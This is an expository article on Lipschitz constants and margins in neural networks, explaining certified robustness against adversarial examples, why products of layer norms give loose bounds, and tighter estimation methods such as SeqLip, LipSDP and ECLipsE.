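# Lipschitz constants, margins and the sensitivity of trained neural networks

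## What do Lipschitz constants and margins say about adversarial examples?

The Lipschitz constant of a neural network is a limit on how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. A margin measures how far the network is from giving a different answer, either in the scores it computes or in the input itself. A large margin and a small Lipschitz constant together guarantee that no small change to the input can change the answer. Interest in both grew after 2013, when researchers found that image classifiers with excellent test results could fail on images altered too slightly for a person to notice.

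A classifier takes an input x, such as an image's pixel values, and computes a score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order, so the label is the class with the highest logit. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a wrong label of their choosing, and they called the results adversarial examples. Their search was only approximate, but it succeeded for every network and every image they tried. On MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still labelled about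 half of them correctly. The network is therefore extremely sensitive to changes in a few directions and rather insensitive in most. A measure of average sensitivity would miss this problem, whereas the Lipschitz constant measures the worst case.

An attacker's perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed to an input, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure that change. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 lets an attacker change all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by a tenth of their range, for an ℓ2 length of 2.8. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the attacker can change one pixel by a tenth of its range, or all of them equally by less than half a percent.

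Adversarial training perturbs training inputs to raise the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) as much as possible within the budget, then trains the network on them. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right under a stated attack and budget, so a better attack may lower it. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the classifier has been proven to give the correct label under every perturbation within the budget, so no later attack within that budget can lower it.

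### The constant as a largest slope

A function f is L-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs x and y,

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖.

The global Lipschitz constant is the smallest L such that changing any input by a distance ε changes the output by at most Lε. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, loosely describe it as a bound on slope. The local Lipschitz constant is defined the same way, but only for inputs within a small region around one input. It is never larger than the global constant and can be much smaller.

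For a function with many inputs and outputs, the slopes at x are the entries of the Jacobian J(x), the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. For an image classifier, it has a row for each logit and a column for each pixel. A tiny perturbation δ changes the logits by approximately J(x)δ. A matrix's largest singular value, or spectral norm, is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector's Euclidean length, so the spectral norm of J(x) is the slope at x in the steepest direction.

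Over a convex domain (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), the Lipschitz constant equals the largest Jacobian norm. The argument has two halves. Start at any x and take a tiny step in the direction that J(x) stretches most. The ratio of output change to input change then approaches the norm of J(x), so the Lipschitz constant cannot be smaller than that norm, wherever x lies. For the other half, walk in a straight line from x to y. The total change in output is the sum, strictly the integral, of the changes along the way:

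f(y) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ J(x + t(y − x)) (y − x) dt.

If M is the largest Jacobian norm in the domain, the function changes by at most M per unit of distance along the straight line from x to y, so its total change is at most M · ‖y − x‖. Convexity matters because it keeps this line inside the domain. For example, a function that equals 0 on one region and 1 on a separate region has zero slope throughout its domain, but its value differs between the two regions. The condition holds for images, since the box of allowed pixel values is convex and so is a ball around an input.

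The output of interest is often a single number, such as the gap between two logits, in which case the Jacobian is a single row, the gradient. How much a unit perturbation can change that number depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation. Suppose the gradient is (3, −4). To first order, the best step of ℓ2 length 1 follows the gradient and changes the output by 5, the gradient's ℓ2 norm. An ℓ∞ step of size 1 can move each coordinate by 1 in the direction that increases the output, which changes it by 3 + 4 = 7, the gradient's ℓ1 norm. In general, the largest first-order change from a unit perturbation is the dual norm of the gradient. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, therefore take the largest dual norm of the gradient as the Lipschitz constant of a smooth single-valued function.

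Most networks in this literature use the ReLU, a unit that outputs max(0, z), so they are not smooth. A ReLU network is linear on each of many pieces of the input space, with kinks where the pieces meet, and it has no Jacobian at the kinks. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, rely on Rademacher's theorem, which guarantees that a Lipschitz function has derivatives almost everywhere. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, handle the remaining points with the generalised Jacobian, which at a kink consists of the Jacobians of the adjoining pieces and all their weighted averages. A weighted average of matrices never has a larger norm than the largest of them, so the kinks do not raise the maximum. The Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is therefore the largest Jacobian norm among its linear pieces,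 although finding a piece that attains it may be very hard.

Software can compute the wrong slope for a ReLU network. The function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. Jordan and Dimakis point out that the software library PyTorch computes a slope of 2 at x = 0, because it sets the ReLU's derivative at zero to 0. They also proved that the weights that allow this kind of error form a set of measure zero among all possible weights, so such a network would arise only by coincidence or deliberate construction.

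### The certificate

The term "margin" has two meanings here. The logit margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. It is positive when the network labels the input correctly, and computing it takes one run of the network. The input-space margin is the distance, in a stated norm, from an input to the nearest point that the network labels differently. This is the margin that matters for adversarial examples, but it is hard to compute for a deep network. The Lipschitz constant converts the logit margin into a lower bound on the input-space margin.

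Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, give the conversion in its usual form. Let F(x) be the vector of logits, and suppose F is L-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm. Let c be the correct class and j any other. The label remains c as long as the gap F_c − F_j stays positive for every j. Each gap is the product of F with a vector that has 1 in place c, −1 in place j and zeros elsewhere. The length of that vector is √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality a perturbation δ can change the gap by at most

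√2 · ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂.

Every gap starts at or above the logit margin m(x). After the perturbation every gap is therefore at least m(x) − √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂, which is positive whenever

‖δ‖₂ < m(x) / (√2 · L).

No perturbation shorter than this radius changes the label, whichever attack produced it.

If the logit margin is 4 and L = 10, the radius is 4 / (1.414 × 10), or about 0.28. A perturbation of length 0.283 moves the logit vector by at most 2.83. That movement reduces the margin most when it lowers the correct logit by 2 and raises a rival by 2, which closes the gap of 4 exactly. On an MNIST image, a perturbation of length 0.28 could change one pixel by 28% of its range or every pixel by 1%.

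The factor √2 is specific to the ℓ2 norm. For a general ℓp norm on both inputs and logits, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, derive the factor 2^(1 − 1/p), which is 2 for ℓ∞. No such factor is needed if one bounds the slope of each gap F_c − F_j directly instead of bounding the whole logit vector. Weng and colleagues draw this version as a double cone. From its value at x, the gap can fall no faster than a straight line with slope −L, and the certified radius is the distance at which that line reaches zero. In their experiments, Tsuzuku and colleagues used an intermediate version. They bounded the Lipschitz constant of the network up to its last layer, then multiplied it by the distance between the last-layer weights of the two classes.

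Once L is known, the guarantee takes very little computation. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) report in *Lipschitz Thinking* that it takes a single forward pass for networks whose design keeps the constant under control. In a 1-Lipschitz network, which is built so that its global constant cannot exceed 1, the ℓ2 radius is the logit margin divided by √2. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) have scaled such networks to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

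### Why a large constant proves nothing

A small Lipschitz constant together with a large margin at an input proves that the network is robust there. A small constant alone is not enough. With L = 1 and a logit margin of 0.1, for example, the certified radius is only 0.07. A large constant doesn't establish whether the network is robust at a given input, and there are several ways a network with a large constant can still be robust there.

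The steepest place may be far from the input in question. Or it may be close by but very narrow: a slope of 1,000 that lasts for a distance of 0.0001 changes a logit by 0.1, which is no threat to a margin of 4. The steep direction may also be one in which the correct class gains on its rivals. The cleanest case is a network whose logits all rise and fall together. Add the same wildly steep function h(x) to every logit, and the Lipschitz constant of the logit vector becomes as large as one likes. Every gap between logits stays as it was, so no label changes anywhere and every input-space margin is the same as before. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, observe that the usual training loss does not change under such an addition either, so nothing in the loss itself discourages it. This is a good reason to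 bound the gaps and not the logits. (Multiplying all logits by ten likewise leaves every label alone while it raises the constant tenfold, but there the logit margin grows in step.)

### From layer norms to local constants

Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed the asymmetry when they introduced Lipschitz constants to the study of adversarial examples. They proposed diagnosing a network's instability layer by layer. A ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so a layer that multiplies by a weight matrix W and then applies ReLUs has a Lipschitz constant no larger than the spectral norm of W. The bounds for successive layers multiply, so if one layer can at most double a distance and the next can at most triple it, the two together can at most multiply it by six. The product of all the layers' norms is called the product bound, and Scaman and Virmaux credit it as the first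 upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant.

For AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier from 2012, the layer bounds ranged from 2.75 in the first layer to 11 in the fifth. Each is modest, but the product of all eight, which is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, is about 790,000. Szegedy and colleagues called the figures consistent with the adversarial examples they had found, but stressed that large upper bounds do not imply that such examples exist. They suggested penalising the layer bounds during training. The figures are at most suggestive evidence of what causes adversarial examples, because the product can be much larger than the true constant.

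Hein and Andriushchenko objected to using a global constant. They argued that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between classes, where few inputs lie. These sharp changes determine the global constant, so it gives a poor guarantee for inputs in the flat regions. They therefore used a local constant for each gap F_c − F_j, defined as the largest dual norm of the gap's gradient within a distance R of the input. The local constant holds only within that distance, so the certified radius is the smaller of R and the smallest ratio of gap to local constant over all rival classes.

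The choice of R is therefore a trade-off. Consider the earlier input with a logit margin of 4, assuming it has only one rival class. If the slope of the gap stays below 5 within a distance of 0.5, the ratio is 0.8, but the proof covers only the ball, so the certified radius is 0.5. If the slope stays below 6 within a distance of 0.7, the ratio is 0.67, and so is the certified radius. A still larger ball may include a steeper slope, which would lower the radius again. Hein and Andriushchenko choose the R that gives the largest certified radius. For a linear classifier, whose slope is the same everywhere, their bound is exactly the input-space margin. Their proof required smooth networks, and Weng and colleagues extended it to ReLU networks the following year.

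The gain looked large. In networks with one hidden layer, Hein and Andriushchenko compared radii from their local constants with radii from a global one. Without regularisation, the global radius averaged 0.69 of the local radius on MNIST and 0.22 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. In the most extreme case the local radius was almost eight times as large. But their "global constant" was a product bound, so the comparison mixes two improvements, a smaller region and a tighter calculation. Tsuzuku and colleagues separated the steps with a chain of inequalities:

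margin / upper bound on L ≤ margin / global L ≤ margin / local L ≤ smallest adversarial perturbation.

For an ordinarily trained MNIST network, the researchers estimated that replacing the global constant with the local one enlarged the radius by only 13%. Most of the shortfall came from the upper bound on the constant. Even the local radius was about 1.8 times smaller than the perturbations an attack needed. These are estimates for one network, based on the steepest gradients the researchers could find, but they suggest that the trouble with early global certificates came more from how people calculated the constant than from its being global.

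A robust classifier also does not have to change sharply between classes. Huster and colleagues proved that if any two examples with different labels are more than a distance c apart, some function with a Lipschitz constant of 2/c labels all of them correctly, even after any perturbation shorter than c/2. The function they construct equals 1 or −1 at each example and falls linearly to zero at a distance of c/2. On MNIST, 95% of the images are at least 4.06 from the nearest image of another digit in the ℓ2 norm, which would allow a certified radius of about 2. Huster and colleagues concede that their function would probably do badly on new images. Their proof shows that a small global Lipschitz constant is compatible with perfect accuracy on well-separated examples, but it does not show whether training can find a network that has both.

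## How loose is the product of layer norms, and why?

The quickest way to bound L from above is to multiply the norms of the layers. This product is never smaller than L, so every certificate built on it is valid. In a deep network, though, it can exceed the steepest measured slope by dozens of orders of magnitude. The looseness arises between the layers, as a network with two hidden units can show.

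### From composition to a product

Suppose g is k₁-Lipschitz and h is k₂-Lipschitz. Then for any inputs x and y,

‖h(g(x)) − h(g(y))‖ ≤ k₂ · ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ k₂ · k₁ · ‖x − y‖,

so h(g(x)) is k₁k₂-Lipschitz. In a feedforward network, layers of the form Wx + b alternate with activations such as the ReLU. The bias b cancels when one subtracts two outputs of the same layer, and the ReLU contributes a factor of 1, so for K weight matrices

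L ≤ ‖W_K‖ · … · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖.

In the ℓ2 norm, each factor is a spectral norm. In the ℓ∞ norm, it is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the matrix.

Other kinds of layer also contribute a constant to the product. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, use 1 for max-pooling and the largest scale factor for batch normalisation, which rescales each feature separately. A residual block adds its input to the output of a few layers, x + g(x), and counts as 1 plus the constant of g. A convolution is a linear map, so it has a spectral norm too, but its matrix can be too large to write out. Scaman and Virmaux avoid this problem with the power method. They start from a random vector, then repeatedly apply WᵀW and rescale the result until the vector converges to the direction that W stretches most. Computing the whole bound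 requires the weights but no data, which largely explains why people keep using it.

Layer by layer, the AlexNet bounds from Szegedy and colleagues multiply as follows:

| Layer | Bound on the norm | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 | 193 |
| Convolution 4 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
| Convolution 5 | 11 | 15,881 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | 49,550 |
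| Fully connected 2 | 4 | 198,198 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 | 792,792 |

Scaman and Virmaux repeated the exercise on AlexNet with a different set of trained weights and obtained 36 million, about 46 times as much.

### The smallest example

The function |x| has a slope of −1 or 1 everywhere except at zero, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. As a ReLU network it is

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), and the last layer adds the two units. Each weight matrix has spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2.

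A step from x = 3 to x = 4 shows where the factor of 2 is lost. The first layer turns this step of length 1 into (1, −1), which has length √2, the most its norm allows. The second unit is off at both ends of the step, so the ReLU leaves only (1, 0), of length 1. The last layer stretches a vector by √2 only if it points along (1, 1), and it turns (1, 0) into 1. The ReLU and the mismatch in direction therefore each reduce the change in output by a factor of √2 relative to the bound.

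Huster and colleagues proved that no ReLU network can compute |x| with a product of ℓ∞ layer norms below 2. For a function along a line, they add the sizes of all the changes in slope to the absolute values of the slope at the two far ends. The slope of |x| changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end, for a total of 4. The input x has a constant slope of 1, so its total is 2. Passing a function through a ReLU cannot increase its total, and a weighted sum of functions has at most the weighted sum of their totals. A ReLU network whose ℓ∞ layer norms multiply to k therefore has a total of at most 2k, so k must be at least 2 to compute |x|.

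The same argument shows that the product bound is even looser for functions that oscillate. If a wave's slope swings between 1 and −1, each full period adds 4 to the total change in slope. Whatever its weights, a network that computes n periods of the wave must have a product bound of at least roughly 2n, while its Lipschitz constant remains 1.

### When the bound is exact

The Jacobian of a ReLU network at an input x is

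J(x) = W_K D_{K−1} W_{K−1} … D₁ W₁,

where each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on at x and a 0 for every unit that is off. The Lipschitz constant is the largest norm this product can have. The product bound multiplies the separate norms instead, as if every layer could do its worst to the same perturbation.

Scaman and Virmaux describe the conditions under which the product of layer norms would equal the network's Lipschitz constant. Each weight matrix has one input direction that it stretches most, which it maps to a corresponding output direction. The activation must preserve the length of a vector in that output direction, so every unit involved must be on. The vector must then point in the direction that the next matrix stretches most. These conditions must hold at every layer for the same input x.

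Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* that the bound is exact for a single layer consisting of a generic square weight matrix followed by an activation, because some input puts every unit at its steepest point. The bound can become loose when a second weight matrix follows.

How much a mismatch loosens the bound depends on the weights, but Scaman and Virmaux worked out a random case. Suppose each matrix stretches one direction far more than all others, and these directions are unrelated from layer to layer. Let u be the unit vector that leaves one layer and v the unit vector that the next layer stretches most. The fraction of the stretch that remains is the absolute value of the sum of uᵢvᵢ over the units that are on. In a wide layer, about half of these terms are positive and half negative. The sum is largest in absolute value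 when only the units with terms of one sign are on, and even then it is only about 1/π, or 0.32. Each activation layer therefore reduces the stretch by a factor of at least three or so. A network with five weight matrices has four activation layers, so the product bound is too large by a factor of about π⁴, or nearly 100.

Real layers should lose less than this through misalignment, because they also stretch their second and third directions considerably, so a perturbation that misses the top direction may still grow. However, the calculation allows any pattern of units to be on, and there may be no input that produces the most favourable pattern.

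### The measured gap

With only two inputs, a fine grid can find the steepest slope of a network almost exactly. Scaman and Virmaux trained ReLU networks with 20 units per layer to fit the same random smooth function of two variables, and compared the product bound with the result of a grid search:

| Layers | Product bound | Steepest slope on the grid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 6.56 | 5 |
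| 5 | 134 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 6.51 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

The networks all approximate the same function, so we would expect their slopes to be similar. The slopes are within a factor of three of each other, but the product bound grows almost 600-fold.

Khromov and Singh also built a two-dimensional problem, with 45 training points from three overlapping classes, and trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 units until it labelled every point correctly. The largest Jacobian norm at the training points, which is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, was 135.8. Sampling a million points in the surrounding square raised this lower bound to 144.2, while the product bound was 389.1.

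The dense estimate in this experiment, 144.2, must be very close to the true global constant. Khromov and Singh's fully connected networks have no biases, and a ReLU network without biases has the same Jacobian all along any ray from the origin. The square contains the origin, so sampling it densely covers every direction in the plane. (When they doubled the width of the square, the estimate stayed at 144.2, as expected.) The product bound is therefore too large by a factor of 2.7, so it can be reasonable for a shallow network.

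Khromov and Singh trained three copies of ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet and computed Jacobian norms at 200,000 training images. The product of layer norms exceeded the largest of these Jacobian norms by about 40 orders of magnitude. Spread evenly over 50 layers, this gap is a factor of about 6 per layer, which is no more remarkable than the AlexNet norms above. The product was already near 10²⁷ at initialisation.

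Sampling can miss steeper places, so ResNet50's true constant could in principle lie anywhere in that gap. Other comparisons also find large gaps, though none as large as this. Kuang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the product bound was too large by factors ranging from 100 to more than 10²⁰. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zou, Balan and Singh, 2018) combines the norms of the convolutional layers in AlexNet and GoogLeNet using a linear program, which generally gives a tighter bound than multiplying them. The resulting bounds were still about three orders of magnitude above the largest local values the researchers could find numerically. The changes they measured on ImageNet images were another three orders of magnitude lower. These comparisons use squared lengths, so each gap is a factor of about 30 in the usual Lipschitz constant.

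Theory can locate the true constant more precisely at initialisation. *Optimal estimates for the ℓp-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) studies very wide ReLU networks with one output, no biases and random weights on the scale of He initialisation, a common choice for ReLU networks. A hidden layer with such weights preserves the length of a vector on average, but it stretches some directions much more. A standard result on random matrices puts the spectral norm of its weight matrix at about 2.8. The product bound assumes that a perturbation lies along one of the most stretched directions at every layer, so each further hidden layer multiplies the bound by about 2.8.

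Dirksen and colleagues proved that the true ℓ2 constant, for d inputs and h hidden layers, is of the order of

√(d · ln(e · h)).

Going from 1 to 50 hidden layers raises this expression by a factor of 2.2 and the product bound by a factor of more than 10²². The theorem requires layers far wider than those used in practice, and it does not cover trained weights or the convolutions and residual blocks of a ResNet50. It still shows that a network at initialisation can have a very large product bound without being much steeper than a shallow one.

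Small networks show the same divergence. Khromov and Singh compared untrained networks with different numbers of 64-unit hidden layers on MNIST1D, a set of 40-number signals modelled on MNIST. As the number of hidden layers increased from two to five, the product bound rose slightly, while the largest measured Jacobian norm fell steeply.

### Four sources of looseness

Kuang and colleagues attribute the looseness to dead neurons, biases, the scaling of individual units and ill-conditioned weight matrices. They build a toy model for each.

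A dead neuron is one that stays off, or otherwise constant, for every input. Consider two units in sequence:

y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y).

The product bound is 1000 × 1000 = 10⁶. But y is never negative, so the second ReLU never receives a positive number, z is always 0, and the true Lipschitz constant is 0. In a larger network the dead part may be harder to spot. Kuang and colleagues describe a unit with an output weight of a million that responds only when an earlier unit's value lies within a certain interval. The unit makes the network a million times steeper only if some input brings the earlier unit's value into that interval, and the layer norms don't show whether any input does.

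Biases drop out of the product bound altogether, yet they determine where each unit switches on. Take 100 hidden units that all receive the input x with weight 1, and let their output weights alternate between −1 and 1:

f(x) = −ReLU(x + b₁) + ReLU(x + b₂) − ReLU(x + b₃) + … + ReLU(x + b₁₀₀).

Both weight matrices have norm 10, so the product bound is 100 whatever the biases are. If every bias is 1, the units cancel in pairs, so f is zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0. If the biases instead alternate between 1 and −1, only the 50 units with bias 1 are on for x between −1 and 1. Those units all have output weight −1, so the slope there is −50. The same weights give a constant of 0 or 50, depending on whether the biases make the units' slopes cancel or add. Many tighter methods, including those based on semidefinite programming, also ignore biases, so their bounds must hold for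 the worst choice of biases.

Rescaling individual units can make the product bound of any ReLU network arbitrarily large without changing the function it computes, because ReLU(cx) = c · ReLU(x) for any c > 0. In the |x| network, multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 100 and dividing its outgoing weight by 100 leaves the output unchanged. The weight matrices become (100, −1) and (0.01, 1), with norms of about 100 and 1, so the product bound rises from 2 to about 100.

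One can also reverse this trick and look for the scaling that minimizes the product. Kuang and colleagues did so for a network with three weight layers, trained on MNIST. Rescaling alone lowered the bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds, while a semidefinite method took almost five minutes to reach 17.88. Rescaling therefore achieved more than half of the semidefinite method's improvement without analyzing which units are on. But poor scaling accounted for a factor of only 1.2 in this network, whereas in the toy model the factor can be arbitrarily large.

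A weight matrix is ill-conditioned if it stretches some directions far more than others. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the opposite. Each matrix has norm 10, so the product bound is 100. But with no activation between them, the second layer undoes the first and returns the original input, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. Rescaling individual units would remove the gap in this example, but not in a version where the stretched direction is an equal mixture of both coordinates.

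Kuang and colleagues proved that, for linear networks whose layers multiply to the identity, the product bound equals the true Lipschitz constant of 1 exactly when every matrix stretches all directions equally. Wide random layers violate this condition, since they stretch some directions by a factor of 2.8 and others hardly at all. A linear network is a crude model of a real one, as Kuang and colleagues acknowledge, but it shows the misalignment that Scaman and Virmaux described, without units switching on and off.

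The weight matrices alone are enough to correct the looseness from poor scaling and much of the looseness from misalignment. The looseness from dead neurons and biases is harder to correct, because it depends on which units the inputs can switch on together.

### What a large product permits one to infer

Ordinary training does nothing in particular to keep the product of layer norms small, so a deep network will usually have a large one whether or not it is unusually sensitive. A large product is therefore very weak evidence about the network's sensitivity.

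The product bound is also not a sound way to rank networks. It depends on how the weights represent a function as well as on the function itself, so two networks that agree on every input can have product bounds of 2 and 100. Comparisons across depths are even less reliable, as the ten-layer network in Scaman and Virmaux's experiment shows. The 46-fold difference between the two AlexNets may or may not reflect a real difference in sensitivity.

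Even within a single network, the product bound can fail to track sensitivity. Khromov and Singh trained a small network on MNIST1D with a penalty on the largest Jacobian norm at the training points. The penalty improved the test loss but hardly changed the product bound, so monitoring only the product would have missed the penalty's effect.

A large product gives a valid certificate, but the radius it certifies is too small to be useful. With a logit margin of 10 and AlexNet's product of 790,000 as L, the certified ℓ2 radius is about 0.000009, and for ResNet50 it would be dozens of orders of magnitude smaller. A large product does not imply that the true constant is small, however. Scaman and Virmaux left open whether AlexNet's constant is close to their upper bounds or far below them, and lower bounds from sampled images cannot settle the question for the whole input space.

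Although a large product of layer norms is only weak evidence that a network is steep, a small product guarantees that it isn't steep anywhere. Researchers therefore train networks to keep the product small, which can also make the bound much tighter.

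## What do tighter upper bounds achieve, and at what cost?

Once a network is trained, its layer norms are fixed, so a larger certified radius requires a tighter bound on L. Halving the bound doubles the radius. Since 2018, researchers have developed several ways to improve on the product bound. The gains vary greatly between networks, and the computation required grows quickly with network size.

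### Why nobody computes the exact constant of a large network

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even for ReLU networks with only two weight matrices. That makes it at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. Their proof amounts to studying a network that adds up n hidden units:

f(x) = ReLU(w₁ · x) + … + ReLU(wₙ · x).

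The gradient at x is the sum of the weight vectors of the units that are on. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, any combination of units can be on, so the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector you can get by adding some of the weight vectors together. With 100 units there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and in general no known method avoids searching a large share of them.

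This rules out an efficient algorithm that is exact for every network, unless P = NP, but leaves open whether one could always come close. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) shows a limit on how close, using a deep ReLU network that takes a single number as its input. The construction starts from a logic puzzle in which the goal is to satisfy as many as possible of a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables. The network divides an interval into one piece for every way of answering the puzzle, and its slope on each piece is proportional to the number of conditions satisfied, so the steepest piece corresponds to the best answer. Since the puzzle is hard even to approximate, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor smaller than 22/21, or about 5%, of the true constant, again unless P = NP.

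Both results concern the worst case, so an upper bound may still be close to the true Lipschitz constant for a particular network, and exact computation may be feasible for a small one.

### SeqLip: one activation layer at a time

The product bound ignores how the ReLUs between two layers limit the alignment of the directions those layers stretch most. Scaman and Virmaux's SeqLip accounts for this one activation layer at a time. It lets each unit be on or off independently, even if no input produces the resulting pattern. It then factors each inner weight matrix into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, and assigns the square root of the stretch to the activation layer on either side. This lets SeqLip search each activation layer separately for the on/off pattern that gives the largest norm. The bound is the product of these norms.

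The network |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has only one activation layer. When one unit is on, the slope is 1 or −1, and when both are on, their slopes cancel. SeqLip therefore gives a bound of 1, while the product bound is 2.

In deeper networks, SeqLip improved the bound but did not make it tight. For the four-layer network with two inputs from the grid-search experiment, it lowered the bound from 33.0 to 21.5, against a steepest slope of 6.56. For the ten-layer network, the bound fell from 19,248 to 2,463, which is still 144 times the steepest slope. On a ten-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST, the bound fell from 4.5 million to 820,000, while the steepest slope that a random search found was 108. For AlexNet, the bound fell from 36 million to 5.45 million.

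SeqLip's values for wide layers are not guaranteed upper bounds. A layer of 20 units has about a million on/off patterns, so a computer can try them all. For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux used a greedy search, which may miss the worst pattern and return a value that is too low. The shortfall was at most 1% wherever they could check. For AlexNet, they also kept only the 200 largest singular values of each layer. A certificate needs a guaranteed upper bound, so Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) left SeqLip out of their comparisons in *ECLipsE*.

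### LipSDP: slope limits as inequalities

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, obtained a guaranteed bound without searching over patterns. Their method, LipSDP, relies on the fact that a ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1. If its input changes by d, its output changes by some amount a between 0 and d, so

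a(d − a) ≥ 0.

The |x| network shows how such inequalities lead to a Lipschitz bound. Suppose x changes by d, and the outputs of the two units change by a and b. The second unit receives −x, so its inequality is b(−d − b) ≥ 0. One can check by multiplying out that

d² − (a + b)² = 2a(d − a) + 2b(−d − b) + (d − a + b)².

No term on the right can be negative, so the change in the network's output, a + b, is never larger than the change in its input. This proves that the Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

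The proof depends on choosing the right multiplier for each inequality, in this case 2 and 2. For a larger network, LipSDP looks for non-negative multipliers and the smallest number ρ for which the same kind of argument works, and the bound is √ρ. The leftover term must be a quadratic expression that is never negative, which is equivalent to a certain matrix having no negative eigenvalues. Minimising a linear quantity under such a condition is a semidefinite program, and solvers can find its global optimum. (Other researchers use the same inequalities to design layers with a guaranteed constant.)

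Each neuron can have its own multiplier, or all the neurons in a layer can share one to save time. Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a version with multipliers for pairs of neurons and reported that its bounds almost equalled a lower bound on the true constant, but this version is not valid. Its extra inequalities imply that if the inputs to two units change by the same amount, their outputs must also change by the same amount, but one unit may be on and the other off. Pauli and colleagues published a counterexample in 2021, so only the versions with one multiplier per neuron or per layer give certificates.

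Both Fazlyab and colleagues and Xu and Sivaranjani use 0 and 1 as the slope limits for the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation. Luo and colleagues point out that its steepest slope is only 1/4. Using 1/4 as the upper limit lowers the bound by a factor of four for every sigmoid layer, without extra computation.

### ECLipsE: the same program in pieces

LipSDP uses a single matrix condition that covers the whole network. For n hidden layers of m neurons each, Xu and Sivaranjani give its computational complexity as order n⁴m⁴, so doubling the depth multiplies the computation by 16. Their method, ECLipsE, splits this condition exactly into a chain of conditions, each no larger than one layer, which is possible because each layer interacts only with its neighbours. It then sets the multipliers layer by layer, from input to output, so the computation grows only as n · m⁴.

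The product bound passes a single number from layer to layer, the largest possible length of the change so far. ECLipsE passes a matrix describing an ellipsoid that contains the possible changes. If the ellipsoid is long in one direction and the next layer mainly stretches another, the bound grows by a factor smaller than the layer's norm. ECLipsE may lose some accuracy because it chooses each matrix by considering only the next layer.

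A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses one multiplier per layer and computes it from a formula instead of solving a semidefinite program. With this formula, each activation layer can lower the bound by at most a factor of √2 relative to the product. For the |x| network, ECLipsE gives the exact value of 1 and ECLipsE-Fast gives √2.

Xu and Sivaranjani compared the methods on networks with random weights and 80 neurons per layer:

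| Method | Share of product bound, 20 layers | Time | Share of product bound, 100 layers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipSDP, one multiplier per neuron | 0.765 | 303 s | – | over 15 min |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per layer | 0.878 | 125 s | – | over 15 min |
| ECLipsE | 0.765 | 28 s | 0.557 | 157 s |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 0.881 | 0.05 s | 0.751 | 0.14 s |

ECLipsE matches LipSDP's accuracy in about a tenth of the time, so looking only one layer ahead loses very little accuracy. But both bounds are only modestly better than the product of the layers' spectral norms. Even with 100 layers, the best bound enlarges the certified radius by a factor of 1.8, or about 0.6% per layer. If these networks behave anything like the very wide random ones that Dirksen and colleagues analysed, their true Lipschitz constants are probably far lower than even the best bound.

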